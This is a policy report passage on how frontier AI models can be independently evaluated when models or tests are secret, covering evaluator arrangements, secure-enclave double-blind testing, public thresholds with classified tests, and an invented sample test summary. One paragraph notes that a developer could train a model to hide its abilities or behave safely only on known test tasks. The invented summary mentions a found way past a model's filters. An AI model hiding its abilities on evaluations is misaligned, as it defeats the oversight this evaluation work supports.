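| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication | Protection from removal | Remit |
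|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | Strong on nuclear questions; depth of access to the model unpublished | Mostly | No; the system card mentions the tests but gives no results | None known | Nuclear and radiological only |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Strong, including unreleased models and reduced safeguards | Partial; the Pentagon takes part and the White House has sought informal reports | Stopped in 2026 | Weak; the government fired one director within days | Mainly cyber, chemical and biological; loss of control unclear |
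| UK AISI | Often strong on commercial models; none known on classified US versions | Good, though its parent department promotes AI use | Yes, but selective | Weak; developers and the US government can limit access | Includes loss of control |
| OpenAI's cleared staff | Potentially the deepest on classified versions | No | Only with company and Pentagon approval | Weak; either can remove them | Could include loss of control |
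| Proposed research centers | Strong on the classified benchmark | From developers, yes; from the Pentagon, no | No public report planned | Some, through multiyear agreements | Mainly cyber |
| METR at Anthropic | Near employee level; no customer data or architecture | Good, but Anthropic chose it | Yes, with redactions that METR can dispute | Weak; the arrangement is voluntary | Includes loss of control |
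| OpenAI's four assessors | Varies; no classified access announced | Partial; OpenAI chose them and approves some staff | Varies by assessor | Weak; short pilot agreements | Strong on loss of control |

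## Can secret models be checked without clearing every checker?

Clearances take months and reach few people, so it matters how much a checker needs to see. Engineers have built ways to test a model without showing its weights to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. Policy writers have proposed a simpler remedy, which is for officials to keep a test secret but publish its purpose and outcome.

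### Running the model inside protected hardware

The technical proposals use chips with a secure enclave, a protected area where data stays encrypted even while the chip is processing it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that each chip uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone relying on the enclave can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected. The company that owns the computer can't read the enclave's memory or swap the program unnoticed. The protection could still fail if the manufacturer and the cloud provider colluded, the chip's secrets leaked or the software had a fault.

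A design presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, would use this hardware to give evaluators a view of a model's internals:

1. The model runs inside the protected hardware, where the evaluator can't copy its weights.
2. The evaluator sends requests through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which returns internal signals but not the weights themselves.
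3. A controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave, because an evaluator who collected enough signals might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

The aim is to find suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. The paper's formal contribution is a threat model, which sets out the attacks the design must withstand, and an analysis of the remaining risks. The design limits what an evaluator could extract, but the paper doesn't prove that nothing leaks. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production, but someone still has to build the interface and show that it works. It reports no measured cost.

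Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has measured how much a related design slows evaluation. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Protected hardware slowed the evaluation by 33 to 38 percent, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software, so they have an interest in the result.

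The evaluation tool causes most of the difference. A model normally runs fast because the software records a sequence of operations once and replays it for each new word. The tool must run the operations one at a time to copy out the internal signals, and the hardware must encrypt many more exchanges between processors. The tool is slow even without encryption. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the protection. That is nearly five times as long as ordinary use, which is probably acceptable for a two-week test but not for monitoring a busy service.

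### Hiding the test from the developer

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most work on secure access protects only the developer. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need a model's internals, for example, while the developer wants to know what the evaluator is doing with them.

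Evaluators have two main reasons to hide their questions. The first is to keep the questions out of models' training data, as with the government's classified tests. Trask and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the test could also cheat deliberately, by training a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, on those tasks alone. The second reason is that questions about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves be dangerous.

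In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that protected both sides' secrets. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The method works like this:

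1. One side rents an enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, each with the necessary code. They may hide parts of the code from each other if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Both sides approve the computation.
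5. The enclave runs it and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

The trial fell short of this ideal. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so even an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had to trust it at that point. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They report no scores, so the trial is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini's safety.

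It was still a clear advance on earlier work. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running private tests either through a trusted third party or on protected hardware. That year's trial with Anthropic and UK AISI used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) then argued for secure access to a model's internals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

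### What the hardware can't settle

An enclave can show which model it tested, but customers may be using another one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results, so that customers can check whether they are using the model that passed.

For a military version, the Pentagon would have to run a similar check on its own network and release the result. The check would have to cover the filters as well as the model. If the Pentagon had trained the model further, the identifiers wouldn't match. An outsider would know that the two versions differed, but not whether the military one was less safe.

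The hardware can send the evaluator a score the developer dislikes, but a contract may still require the developer's or the Pentagon's approval before the evaluator shares it with anyone else.

Encryption doesn't make a detailed score or a sensitive answer unclassified either. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method would suit tests by government bodies. It could let an agency test a commercial model without clearing the developer's engineers. But the agency would first have to approve the hardware for classified data, and Google's commercial cloud would not automatically qualify.

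The same idea might help an auditor without clearance test a model trained on Secret reports. She could supply her own unclassified tests, and a cleared official could approve in advance what would leave the enclave, perhaps a single overall score. The government would then need to clear the official who decides what can leave, but not everyone who writes a test. No published trial has tested this arrangement, and the auditor would not see the transcripts, which often show evaluators that a test went wrong.

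### Public thresholds, secret tests

Export controls have long combined public rules with secret methods. De Mooy points out that the government publishes thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, but keeps its assessment methods classified. Under the encryption rules, 56 bits is an important threshold for many products. A company can compare its product's key length with that number without knowing how the NSA attacks ciphers.

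A public threshold could determine which AI models need a review, and a classified test could determine what happens next. Computing power is the easiest threshold to publish because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training ends. The EU sets the threshold for its stricter duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. De Mooy regards such numbers as a screen, not as a measure of danger. A developer could stay just below the threshold, better algorithms could produce the same abilities with less computing power, and later fine-tuning could change what the model can do. She would therefore add capability tests and update the criteria regularly.

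The comparison with encryption is limited because a company chooses its key length but may not know how good a model is at cyberattacks until it has tested the finished product. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by naming a public cyber benchmark and a score above which developers should expect a review, though the classified test would still determine the result.

De Mooy judges the federal review by asking whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. She also proposes what the government should disclose:

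| Question | What De Mooy would require |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, the standard of evidence and an account of how the NSA Director decides |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a legal power and explain why |
| Who gets early access? | Published eligibility criteria |
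| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons with narrow redactions, a way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly counts of reviews, with their durations and outcomes; unclassified summaries for Congress; prompt notice of any restriction |

She would limit the outcomes to approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. If officials failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would have to be told, and repeated failures could end the program unless lawmakers renewed it.

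None of this would require the government to publish any test questions. Yearly counts would show whether any model ever failed and whether reviews ran late, but not whether the tests were any good. Release by default is harder to defend, because an understaffed agency might not finish reviewing a dangerous model in time. But the government showed in June that it can use export powers quickly, and De Mooy's rule would make it explain why whenever it used them.

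Her proposals concern the review before release, so they would reveal nothing about a version built only for the Pentagon unless the rules also required the department to count and report such versions.

### Private questions with published scores

A test can stay secret without being classified. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. Scale withholds the questions from developers who might train on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly.

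The published results include a safety problem that a single score would have hidden. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized that the questions could have harmful uses, and they were no more likely to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low. Developers can act on that finding without seeing the questions.

Readers still have to trust Scale, whose business is building tests for companies and governments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *P4Bench* that a private benchmark leaves the public dependent on its organizer to check the questions, run the test and report honest scores. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Their benchmark covers mathematics, where establishing the right answer is easier than judging how dangerous a chemistry question is.

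Held-out questions can also leak during testing. If an evaluator sends them through a developer's ordinary interface, they arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. A double-blind test would prevent this.

### A sample summary of a classified test

CAISI has shown that it can describe sensitive results in general terms. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI reported, without giving readers the questions, that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of American reference models did.

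An agency could do the same for an American model after a classified cyber test. The following summary is invented:

> Two federal agencies and one cleared outside reviewer, whom the developer did not choose, tested the commercial version of Example-4 (identifier 7F2C) from March 4 to 25. We could fine-tune the model and switch its filters on and off. We gave it between 50 and 100 tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, and it attempted each task ten times. Without filters, the model exceeded the review threshold and outperformed Example-3, the developer's previous public model. With filters on, it completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks. We found one general way past the filters. The developer repaired the fault on March 22, and our attack failed when we repeated it on March 24. The model was approved on condition that the filters stay on for public users. We did not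 test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control, and we did not test any version adapted for a government customer. We are withholding the tasks, the exact threshold and the score for each task because they would show which attacks we can test for. The outside reviewer supports the outcome but thinks ten attempts per task were too few.

The last three entries matter as much as the results because they stop a company from presenting a cyber test as a general safety certificate and help other evaluators decide what to test next.

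| Claim in the summary | What a reader could check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies tested the public version | Whether the identifiers match, if the developer publishes a signed one | The match, if there is no signed identifier |
| Example-4 is better at cyber tasks than Example-3 | How both models do on public cyber tests | The size of the gap on the secret tasks |
| The filters block most attacks | Whether outsiders can get past them | The figure of less than 5 percent |
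| The developer fixed the fault | Whether similar attacks still work | Whether the secret attack itself fails |
| The model exceeded the threshold | Nothing directly | The threshold, the tasks and the scoring |
| The outside reviewer was independent | Any published financial ties, if the summary names the reviewer | Whether officials put pressure on the reviewer |

A customer could therefore test the safeguards she actually uses, but she would have to rely on the agencies' claims about the model's most dangerous abilities. The summary would give her no reason to trust the military version and would include a statement to that effect.

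### Could a summary reveal too much?

Officials could object that even this summary helps an adversary. If they publish an outcome for every model, readers can compare those outcomes with the models' public benchmark scores. Suppose a model that scores 62 percent on a public cyber test falls below the secret threshold, while one that scores 70 percent exceeds it. The threshold probably corresponds to a score between the two. Dates can also help an adversary, because a long review suggests that the testers found a problem.

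Small counts can also identify a model. If agencies reviewed only one model in a year, "one model restricted" would identify it to anyone who had followed that year's releases.

The objection is a good reason to publish less precise figures, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Agencies could give ranges instead of exact scores and combine small counts across several years. The approximate threshold is not much of a secret if developers are supposed to know in advance whether they face a review. Adversaries can run their own tests on any model that is sold publicly, and UK AISI already publishes some of its results, so adversaries would learn little from an official finding that such a model exceeds a cyber threshold.

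The objection is much stronger for a model that only the military uses. An adversary can't test it, may not know it exists and could learn from a published result what American forces can do. The agency could give the full summary to cleared members of Congress and publish only a yearly total for all such models, including how many had an independent review before the military began using them.
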